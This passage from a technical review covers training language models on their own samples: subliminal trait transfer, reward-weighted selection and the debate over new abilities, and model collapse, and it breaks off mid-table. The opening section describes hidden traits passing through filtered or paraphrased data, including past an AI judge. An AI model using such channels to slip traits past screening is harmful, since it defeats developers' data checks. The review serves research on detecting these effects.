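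A prompted or fine-tuned copy, by contrast, shares its base model with the student, so it meets the main condition for transfer. The prompted self-teachers of the previous section are such copies. A developer who uses a system prompt to get better-written answers may also pass on the prompt's other effects. Training on the teacher's full probabilities, as many self-distillation methods do, could make this easier, although Feng and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how on-policy self-distillation affects transfer. They also found that a stronger KL penalty toward the original model increased transfer in a related method, which trains on selected pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Keeping a model close to its starting point to reduce forgetting therefore can't be relied on to keep hidden traits out.

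Removing explicit mentions of a trait from the samples is not enough to stop it from being passed on. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the original result might come from references the filter had missed. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell better than chance which ones carried a trait. Hickok's objection is stronger for ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, an AI judge that knew the trait screened the teacher's answers to general instructions, and the trait still passed, even to other base models. Later work found subtle traces of the trait in the text, which judges and human readers could often spot. Paraphrasing the samples doesn't reliably help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* finds that traits were still transmitted in many configurations.

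Inspecting how the model responds to the data may work better. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients from a steered teacher's text correlate with the vector used to steer it. Amjith and colleagues could identify the planted trait in nearly every student by looking at which words the student's weight changes promote. Researchers have so far tested both methods mostly on simple traits they planted themselves, which are much easier to find than unknown ones.

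## Selecting samples by reward, and whether this adds ability

A reward determines how much each of the model's own samples counts in training, but it adds no text for the model to learn from. Researchers therefore disagree about whether selecting samples by reward can give a model new abilities or only make it more reliable at tasks it could already do.

### What a reward does to the distribution

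Suppose each output y has a weight w(y). A filter uses weights of 0 and 1, and a graded reward uses values in between or above. Training on the weighted samples moves the model toward

q(y) = p(y) · w(y) / Σ p(y′) · w(y′)

If the filter keeps only correct answers, the denominator is the model's success rate. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target of the same form, where the ideal weight is exp(R(y)/β), R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

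Suppose reweighting by reward gives each correct answer a weight of 21 and each wrong answer a weight of 1. A success rate of 30 percent then rises to 90 percent, and one of 2 percent rises to 30 percent. Ideal reweighting never makes a model worse at a problem, and it leaves the relative frequencies of correct answers unchanged.

An output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its weight. Without truncation, every output has some probability, but a solution can be so improbable that sampling almost never finds it. If a solution has probability p, the chance that N samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 0.02, eight samples miss it 85 percent of the time and 64 samples miss it 27 percent of the time. At one in a million, even 10,000 samples miss it 99 percent of the time. Training cannot reinforce a solution that is never sampled, although training on other problems may make that solution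 more likely.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

STaR and Google DeepMind's ReST-EM (2023) both used several rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata note in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) that developers still widely use this kind of filtering, often as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

Filtering for correct answers favors easy problems. If a model writes eight answers per problem, a problem with a success rate of 0.3 contributes 2.4 correct answers on average, and one with a success rate of 0.02 contributes 0.16. The easier problem therefore gets fifteen times as many training examples on average, although the harder one has more room for improvement.

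Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. GRPO, the common method introduced earlier, gives each answer in a group an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Training therefore reinforces rare successes and discourages rare failures most strongly. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is most likely to happen on the problems a model most needs to learn.

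### Better at one attempt, worse at many

Consider a model with a success rate of 0.3 on an easy problem and 0.02 on a hard one. Suppose training changes these rates to 0.9 and 0.001. The average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45. But with a hundred attempts, the original model solves the hard problem 87 percent of the time and the trained model only 10 percent. Both almost always solve the easy one, so the average pass@100 falls from 0.93 to 0.55. The original model has the higher average from seven attempts onward.

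In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
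|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also gradually makes it lose some of them.

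Other evidence supports this conclusion. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a Qwen model solved 23 before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the 23. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, to match the original's entropy, recovered only a little of the loss. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts the model was given.

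Lucky guesses can't fully explain the crossover, though they can matter when a model gets hundreds of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. For 24 of 25 hard grade-school problems, the original model had produced at least one valid solution. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

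### The case for new abilities

The best-known reply, ProRL (NVIDIA, 2025), argues that most experiments stop too early. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. To keep its answers varied, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model used in that penalty. They reported that the trained model learned to solve puzzles on which the original had done poorly.

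In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of the ProRL researchers, retested the ProRL models with far more attempts, usually thousands per question. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, the trained model was right on 96 percent of attempts and the original model, before ProRL training, on 12 percent, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle both solved every one. On a few other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the original model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the original model did.

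This supports the view that losses are more common than gains, but the number of losses is hard to interpret. Random guessing alone would solve nearly every AIME problem in 8,192 attempts, and a trained model that settles on one answer guesses less. Some of the 175 losses may be problems that the model solved only by lucky guesses before training.

Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from a task designed to be unfamiliar. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on a 2010 game about sorting robots in a factory. On one family of problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was very likely below 1 in 4,000. Training with a pass/fail reward did not improve the model's performance on these problems.

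Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. This soon stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test. After they switched back to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. The trained model also did well on some harder and recombined versions of other problems, but it usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

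Partial credit helps because it rewards parts of a solution, which are more probable than the whole. Suppose a program needs three unusual components and the model writes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. The full program appears about once in a billion samples, but about three samples in a thousand contain at least one of the components. Once training has made the components common, complete programs start to appear and training can switch to a pass/fail reward. It seems reasonable to call the result a new ability, even though each update only reweights the model's samples, because the trained model reliably does something the original would practically never have done.

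### When a few successes are enough

Much of the disagreement disappears once we account for how often the starting model produces a complete solution during training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations. None of them solved any held-out sequence in 64 attempts.

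GRPO did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma-3-1B from 0 to 47.6 percent. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training, which was apparently enough for GRPO to start working. Qu then gave the models 100 worked examples of sequences before reinforcement learning. With these examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.0 percent of the held-out problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), and GRPO raised this to 48.2 percent. If reinforcement learning had only made solutions the model could already find more frequent, pass@64 should have risen much less.

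Other experiments with combined skills fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had seen only the separate skills did not improve. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent on chains of four string functions. After a warm-up on combined examples, it reached about 50 percent, or 61 percent on an easier set. But Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning without such a warm-up. Gemma's six problems suggest how both results could be right, since a few lucky successes can replace a warm-up and are easy to overlook.

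A stronger model can also supply the missing successes. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, picked 20 that were at or just beyond its limit, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to those before running GRPO. After three rounds of this, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than the original models', whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that reinforcement learning can build on very little outside help, but not that a model can extend its own limits, because the teacher's solutions are not self-samples.

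All these experiments used fairly small models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and often only a few hundred training steps, so they don't establish an upper limit for frontier models. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1991. No model could have copied that proof from its training data. We don't know how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, because nobody outside OpenAI can sample the original model thousands of times for comparison.

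### Is there always a price?

Ideal reweighting would have raised the hard problem's success rate from 0.02 to 0.30 in the two-problem example, so a fall to 0.001 needs another explanation. One possibility is that improving on one problem makes the model worse at another, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

Liu (October 2026) turned this into a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In Liu's model, a language model chooses among strategies that it uses on all problems. Training multiplies the probability of strategy j by exp(τfⱼ) and then rescales the probabilities, where fⱼ is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ is the amount of training.

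Suppose a model uses algebra on half of its attempts at each problem and a drawing on the other half. Algebra always solves 80 percent of the problems and a drawing always solves the other 20 percent, but neither method works on the other's problems. Pass@1, the average success rate with one attempt, is 0.5. Training the model to use algebra on 90 percent of attempts raises pass@1 to 0.74, but lowers the success rate on the drawing problems from 0.5 to 0.1. Pass@5, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts, falls from 0.97 to 0.88.

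Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. For the original model to overtake the trained one when both get many attempts, the hardest problems must also be solvable only by strategies with below-average success. The tradeoff disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, and it can disappear if a strategy is merely good at nearly all of them.

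The proof helps explain the crossover, but it doesn't settle the dispute about new abilities. Liu's model fixes the set of strategies and how well each one works. Training can't improve a strategy or discover a new one, so the conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a language model can do is largely built into the assumptions. Those assumptions seem to fail for Qu's models and the factory puzzles.

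Competition between problems isn't the only possible cause. Even on a single problem, GRPO can drive out rare correct solutions because it works with small groups. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing a particular rare solution. If μ is the total probability of correct answers, τ now stands for the probability of the rare solution and N is the group size, this chance is

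(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The last two terms subtract groups whose samples are all correct or all wrong, since those groups have no effect. The table shows the result for the invented values μ = 0.3 and τ = 0.02, next to Qwen2.5-7B's average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training with each group size.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | pass@1 | pass@256 |
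|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 68% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 79% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Very small groups often have no effect, and large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight, a common choice, are the worst for pass@256. The match with the formula is partly luck, because other values of μ and τ would move the peak.

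Plyusov and colleagues address this by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − c)^γ, where c is the share of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. This reduces the influence of problems the model already solves often. With groups of eight, it raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6, without extra sampling. Lowering the learning rate to match the smaller updates, without the reweighting, gave 69.2 and 37.8, so smaller updates account for much of the improvement.

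Before training, the same model scored 10.9 on pass@1 and 70.5 on pass@256, so the remedy only restored what ordinary GRPO had lost at 256 attempts. But training with groups of two beat the original model on both measures. A loss at 256 attempts is therefore common but not inevitable, though the curves might still cross with more attempts.

### Sampling different approaches

If a model keeps trying the same approach, more samples add little. A higher temperature varies the wording, but the model may still choose the same algorithm every time. Gurung and colleagues had the model plan different approaches before writing solutions, using two methods. In GROOT, the model draws up a tree of possible approaches and picks several paths through it. In verbalized sampling, it lists approaches with an estimated probability for each. The model then writes a solution for each approach, with the approach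 included in its prompt as a hidden instruction. The researchers remove that instruction and train the model on the correct solutions. This combines selection with training on samples written under a different prompt.

The experiment used programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of 1,833 training problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42, or 60 at a temperature of 1.5. The table gives the trained models' average pass@64, in percent, on hard problems from two other benchmarks, before and after further reinforcement learning.

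| Samples used for training | pass@64 | pass@64 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.2 | 11.4 |
| 4 ordinary | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| 4 ordinary at T = 1.5 | 8.0 | – |
| 64 ordinary at T = 1.5 | 7.9 | – |
| 4 from GROOT | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| 4 from verbalized sampling | 17.5 | 16.0 |

Planned variety helped much more than a higher temperature, even when the high-temperature run drew sixteen times as many samples. Reinforcement learning then added little to the models trained on varied approaches and slightly lowered the score of the one that used verbalized sampling. In a repeat with another 4B model, Nemotron 3 Nano, all the starting models performed about equally well after reinforcement learning, though those trained on varied approaches reached that level faster.

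Even training only on the *wrong* solutions from GROOT and verbalized sampling gave 12.8 and 14.8 percent, well above training on correct ordinary samples. Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than correctness. However, their samples also differ from ordinary ones because the model wrote each solution with a plan in its prompt. The trained model may have learned to commit to a plan early or to reason at greater length, and either habit could help even if the plans were all alike. Training on solutions written from a single repeated plan would separate the effect of these habits from the effect of variety.

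### Tasks the model writes itself

A reward needs problems as well as answers, and people usually supply the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. In one role, the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. Python runs the program and records the output. In the other role, the solver, the same model has to predict the output from the program and the input. Variants ask it to find an input that gives a certain output, or to reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks every answer, so the model never grades itself. (Self-play red teaming also gives a model two roles, but as attacker and defender.)

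The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's depends on the solver's average success rate s on the new task:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise r = 1 − s

Tasks that are trivial or apparently impossible get no reward, which is sensible because the solver can't learn from them. The rule gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although the team describes it as favoring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and a task solved four times gets 0.5.

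After this training, programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average across programming and mathematics benchmarks. The 7B programming model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all its practice tasks were about code. The method removes the need for human-written problems, but the model still relies on what it learned in pretraining, and it can only practice on tasks that a program can check. The proposer is also rewarded only for writing problems that the solver sometimes gets wrong, not for writing useful ones. The average gains don't show whether the models can solve problems they couldn't solve before, because a model that had only become more reliable could improve by the same amount.

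## What happens when training on own samples is repeated

After training a model on its own samples, a developer can draw new samples from the trained model and train again. Small changes add up over repeated rounds, and a setting that helps once may do harm by the tenth. Researchers call this damage "model collapse", though they disagree about what counts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups.

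| Measure | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | any increase; a catastrophic increase; an increase without limit |
| Shape of the distribution | variance shrinks toward zero; rare data disappear; separate clusters of data disappear or blur together; the model produces things that real data never contain |
| Value of additional data | the loss falls with more data at a different rate than it would with real data |

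The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. One team trained an image generator on its own pictures, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another team took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

The definitions can also conflict within one calculation. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to n measurements, draws n new values from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The curve's width eventually shrinks to zero, while its squared distance from the original curve, averaged over runs, grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's center wanders, not because the width shrinks. A few extreme runs dominate that average. In a typical run, the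 width shrinks so fast that the center settles roughly one original standard deviation from where it began.

### Noise that cannot be undone

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates the effect of noise with a fair die. Someone rolls it ten times and reweights it to match the results. A face that never came up now has probability zero, and no later round can bring it back. Each face has a (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16, chance of not appearing in ten rolls, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round.

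A simple measure of the die's diversity is the probability that two rolls differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Each re-estimation from n rolls multiplies the expected value of D by 1 − 1/n, because rolling the new die amounts to picking one of the n recorded rolls at random. Two such picks are the same record with probability 1/n, in which case they must agree. Otherwise they are two independent rolls of the old die, which differ with probability D. With ten rolls per round, D falls from 0.83 to 0.75 on average after one round and to 0.29 after ten. With a thousand rolls per round, D takes about 690 rounds to halve on average.

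This fits with the earlier result that training on exact samples doesn't push the model in any direction on average. Averaged over many runs, the probability of each face stays at 1/6. But each run ends with a die that always shows one face, and that face is equally likely to be any of the six.

Three differences from the die slow this process in a language model. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, a model can generalize to phrases missing from its training text, and the samples are much larger. Still, a phrase that occurs on average once per billion tokens has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a billion-token sample, so sampling noise is likely to remove rare things first.

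### Settings that compound

Altering the sampler changes the model much faster than noise does. Temperatures multiply across rounds, so three perfect rounds of training at T = 0.5 are equivalent to one at T = 0.125, which raises every probability to the eighth power and renormalizes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.996, 0.004 and 0.0000006. Milder settings sharpen the distribution more slowly. From the same starting probabilities, ten rounds at T = 0.9 give 0.875, 0.120 and 0.005. Three rounds at T = 2 give 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, which is close to uniform. Over a real vocabulary, a nearly uniform distribution would produce gibberish.

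*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Marchi and colleagues that repeated training at a temperature other than 1 ends in one of these two ways unless each round includes enough fresh data. The gains from simple self-distillation came from a single round, so they don't show that further rounds would help.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the term "model collapse" to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare data, from late collapse, in which its distribution barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. They name finite samples as the main cause, with further error from imperfect training methods and from models that cannot represent the data exactly.

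For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then read each 64-token block of that text and wrote the next 64 tokens. The next model trained only on these continuations, and so on for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on real text. A perplexity of 34 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

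Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also included passages that the original model would practically never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

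The experiment is weak evidence about sampling noise, the first of the theory's causes, because the models generated text with beam search instead of random sampling. The search kept the five most promising partial continuations at each step and ended with a highly probable one. This alters the distribution drastically, much as a very low temperature does. Beam search can also cause the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Shumailov and colleagues tried to rule out repetition as the cause by penalizing it, and the perplexity doubled.

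In another run, each round included a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. That run also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the two runs are not strictly comparable, but later experiments support the idea that keeping real data helps.

### Replacing data or adding to them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size for training the next model. The loss on real stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. With replacement, the loss rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, as the multiplication of temperatures across rounds would suggest.

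Accumulating data also enlarges the training set, so the team ran a control in which the training set grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic data. The loss still rose, but more slowly. A linear regression model explains why. The table shows how the error adds up in this model, where the noise from one original-sized dataset adds an error of 1.

| Data used in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds |
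|---|---|---|
| only the newest data | 1 | 100 |
| only the newest data, but i times as many | 1/i | 5.2 |
| all data so far | at most 1/i² | at most 1.6 |

With accumulation, the newest data in round i make up 1/i of all the data, so their noise is weighted by 1/i and their squared error by 1/i². Added up over all rounds, the squared error never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's. In the middle row, the sum grows logarithmically, without limit.

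Even with accumulation, an image model trained on faces slowly got worse. Its pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The "real" stories in the language experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so accumulation seems to help by keeping data from the original distribution in the training set, whether people or models wrote that data.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who include members of the same team, argue that it is unrealistic to fear collapse from replacing old data with model samples, because developers keep their old data. This is a good argument about pretraining on the web, but it applies less well to training one model on its own samples, since on-policy methods discard each batch after use. In reinforcement learning, the reward adds outside information in every round, but plain self-training has no comparable source.

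Keeping real data is also harder when nobody can tell it from a model's own text. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this problem as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known class and shows the generator examples from it. The generator must eventually produce only new, valid strings. In the replay version, the opponent may also show the generator's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

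If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the class, replay makes no difference, because the generator can restrict its outputs at the start and later ignore examples that match them. If the number may depend on the language, replay makes generation impossible for some infinite classes. If the generator has to name a whole language instead of single strings, replay can make the task impossible even when there are only finitely many candidates. The game tests whether outputs are valid and new, so it doesn't cover the gradual loss of diversity.

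A similar loop can arise without any training. Druck and Smith had commercial models answer questions using web pages, turned the answers into articles, and gave those articles back to the models as references in later rounds. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, a model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Replacing a single web page with one of these articles could start this, because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality.

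### A larger model and a larger claim

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and continued its pretraining on them. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, the 7B model's average on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and then 58.6. The 13B model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The 7B model's perplexity on its original training corpus rose from 11.0 to 11.8. This is collapse if any increase in loss counts, but it is much milder than the collapse that produced the text about jackrabbits.

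The team also generated three times as much text with the 7B model and kept only a third of it, selected by the model's own perplexity. After one round, the average was 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third, and 59.5 with either the least predictable third or no filter. The filter may have prevented the small first-round loss, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

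A billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's training raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings don't explain the decline. In a second control, training on text from the original corpus raised the 7B model's score to 66.3. That score is hard to believe for a corpus the model had already trained on, and the paper lists the same perplexity for both controls, so the entry may be a mistake.

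Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training. They add that when self-training succeeds, it is probably because people have built outside intelligence into the procedure. The theory predicts the lack of improvement for exact samples. The claim about successful methods goes beyond the experiment, which didn't include a successful method to analyze.

The claim also depends on what counts as outside intelligence. Zhang and colleagues' models improved at programming without correct answers, tests or a stronger model. People did write the problems and choose the temperature and truncation, but if that counts as outside intelligence, almost all training has it. It seems safer to say that something must make the training distribution differ from the model's own in a useful direction. An answer key does this reliably, and a well-chosen sampler sometimes does.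 Running Zhang and colleagues' method for several rounds would show whether the sampler's benefit lasts.

### Random numbers that return every round

In some experiments, text becomes repetitive within a few rounds, much faster than sampling noise should cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced this in their own runs to how vLLM handles random seeds.

To choose a token, vLLM draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It divides each token's probability by its random number and picks the token with the largest result. This method selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. But if an engineer gives a whole batch of prompts the same seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a very small random number is then picked in many unrelated texts at once. If the next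 round uses the same seed, the same tokens are favored again, and training has already made them more probable.

A token with probability p and random number x wins in a share of the texts equal to

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

on average over the numbers of the other tokens. With p = 0.3 and x = 0.2, it wins in 63 percent of the texts. Suppose training closes half of the gap between 0.30 and 0.63. The token's probability is then 0.46, and the same random number makes it win in 79 percent of the texts. After three rounds its probability is 0.76. With a new random number each time, it would have had no average tendency to rise.

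Liu and Han tested this by having models continue openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. In each round they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 continuations from the previous model. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct, before training and after three rounds.

| Seeds | Same for the whole batch | Same in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
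| one seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| one new seed per round | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| one fixed seed per prompt | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| a new seed every time | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurs only when the seed is both shared and repeated across rounds. Seven models from five families fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 under those conditions, while all seven stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. Using a new shared seed in each round is not entirely safe, because in two of three longer runs a single phrase still spread to 15 and 30 percent of the samples by the eighth round.

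The damage is also in the weights. When the researchers sampled the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B with a separate seed for each prompt, the distinct share recovered to 0.82, but one phrase still appeared in 46 percent of the texts.

At a temperature of 0.7, the distinct share declined slowly, and replaying the seed made no difference. With independent seeds, the share fell from 0.99 to 0.92 over six rounds. At a temperature of 1, the same model's share stayed at 0.999 for five rounds, so the decline at 0.7 looks like ordinary repeated tempering.

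This finding applies most directly to a pipeline that Kazdan and colleagues published in 2025, which sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time to vLLM with shared seeds and reused those seeds in later rounds. In the data they released for one round, three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim that this overturns the conclusions of that work. The language experiment of Shumailov and colleagues can't have had this problem, because it used beam search, which makes no random draws, and the slow decline of OLMo-2 doesn't resemble it. Someone would have to check the code behind other reports of rapid repetition to know whether they are affected.

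Independent seeds don't prevent every kind of decline. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly. Over three rounds, the perplexity of their samples under a separate model increased by amounts ranging from a third to about double. The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad and then strings of brackets and punctuation, although nearly all of its four-word sequences were distinct. All the models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and most conditions had only one run, but the difference between seed rules is far larger than the variation between reruns.

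### Fewer words, used more evenly

Granite's brackets show how a model can score well on a measure of diversity while its text falls apart. Diversity measures can also disagree with one another. Rényi entropy, which appeared earlier in the analysis of simple self-distillation, includes several of them in one formula:

H_α(p) = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σᵢ pᵢ^α

At order α = 0, the entropy depends only on how many different items occur, which ecologists call richness. Higher orders give more weight to common items, so they also measure how evenly the text uses different items. Orders 1 and ∞ are limits of the formula. In the table, a distribution loses its rarest item while the other two become equally common. Richness falls, but the entropy of order ∞ rises because the most common item has a smaller share than before.

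| Order | What it depends on | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Turning temperature in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of different items | 1.58 | 1 | 1.035 |
| 1 | ordinary (Shannon) entropy | 1.30 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 2 | chance that two draws coincide | 1.12 | 1 | 0.962 |
| ∞ | probability of the most common item | 0.74 | 1 | 0.927 |

The last column comes from an experiment in which Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds at various temperatures, with five runs per setting. Srivastava measured the word frequencies of every model with the same sampler. All four entropies fell at low training temperatures and rose at high ones. As the training temperature increased, the entropies switched from falling to rising one at a time, starting with the highest order.

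In theory, with unlimited samples and no truncation, every order above 0 should break even at T = 1, and richness should never change. A partial explanation for the difference is that finite samples lose rare words even at T = 1, so richness needs a higher temperature to break even. A simulation with 13,000 draws per round and slight smoothing reproduced the gap between orders 0 and ∞, but Srivastava does not claim to have derived the whole sequence for real models.

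Untruncated training at T = 1 falls between the turning points. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24 percent fewer distinct words than before, yet the entropy of order 2, which rises as the chance that two randomly chosen words match falls, was 0.91 bits higher. Most of that increase came from function words. In the full-length samples, for example, the share of "the" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent. Whether diversity appears to have fallen or risen therefore depends on which measure is used.

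Neither result shows whether the model has become better or worse. In this run, GPT-2's perplexity on a held-out Jane Austen novel rose to 3.8 times its original value. Fine-tuning on human text produced the same combination of fewer words and more even use, but lowered the perplexity to 0.6 times its original value. With a top-p of 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of order-2 entropy but increased the perplexity from 11.6 to 37.3 times its original value, so the smaller entropy loss is not evidence of a partial recovery.

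Truncation helps simple self-distillation in a single round but did serious harm when repeated. In ten settings across five languages and several model families, training with a top-p of 0.8 always gave lower entropy than training without truncation. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 with truncation and by at most 4.7 without it. These models learned to continue general text, so the numbers may not carry over to programming, but they are a good reason to test each round if the Apple method is repeated.

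### Outside checks and several models

Mixing in real text helped here too. Srivastava compared four samplers, and the one with 10 percent real text did the least damage, raising perplexity to 1.6 times its original value. When real text is scarce, another option is to check the samples.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, used four programming models to test checks on self-generated training data. In each of five rounds, a model trained on 5,000 of its own programs. Some runs used every program. Others used an outside check, which accepted programs that compiled or that met fixed rules on length and repetition. In the remaining runs, the model judged its own programs and kept the quarter it rated highest. The table gives pass@1 in percent for the best check of each kind on HumanEval+, a version of the Codex problems with more tests.

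| Model | Before | No check | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
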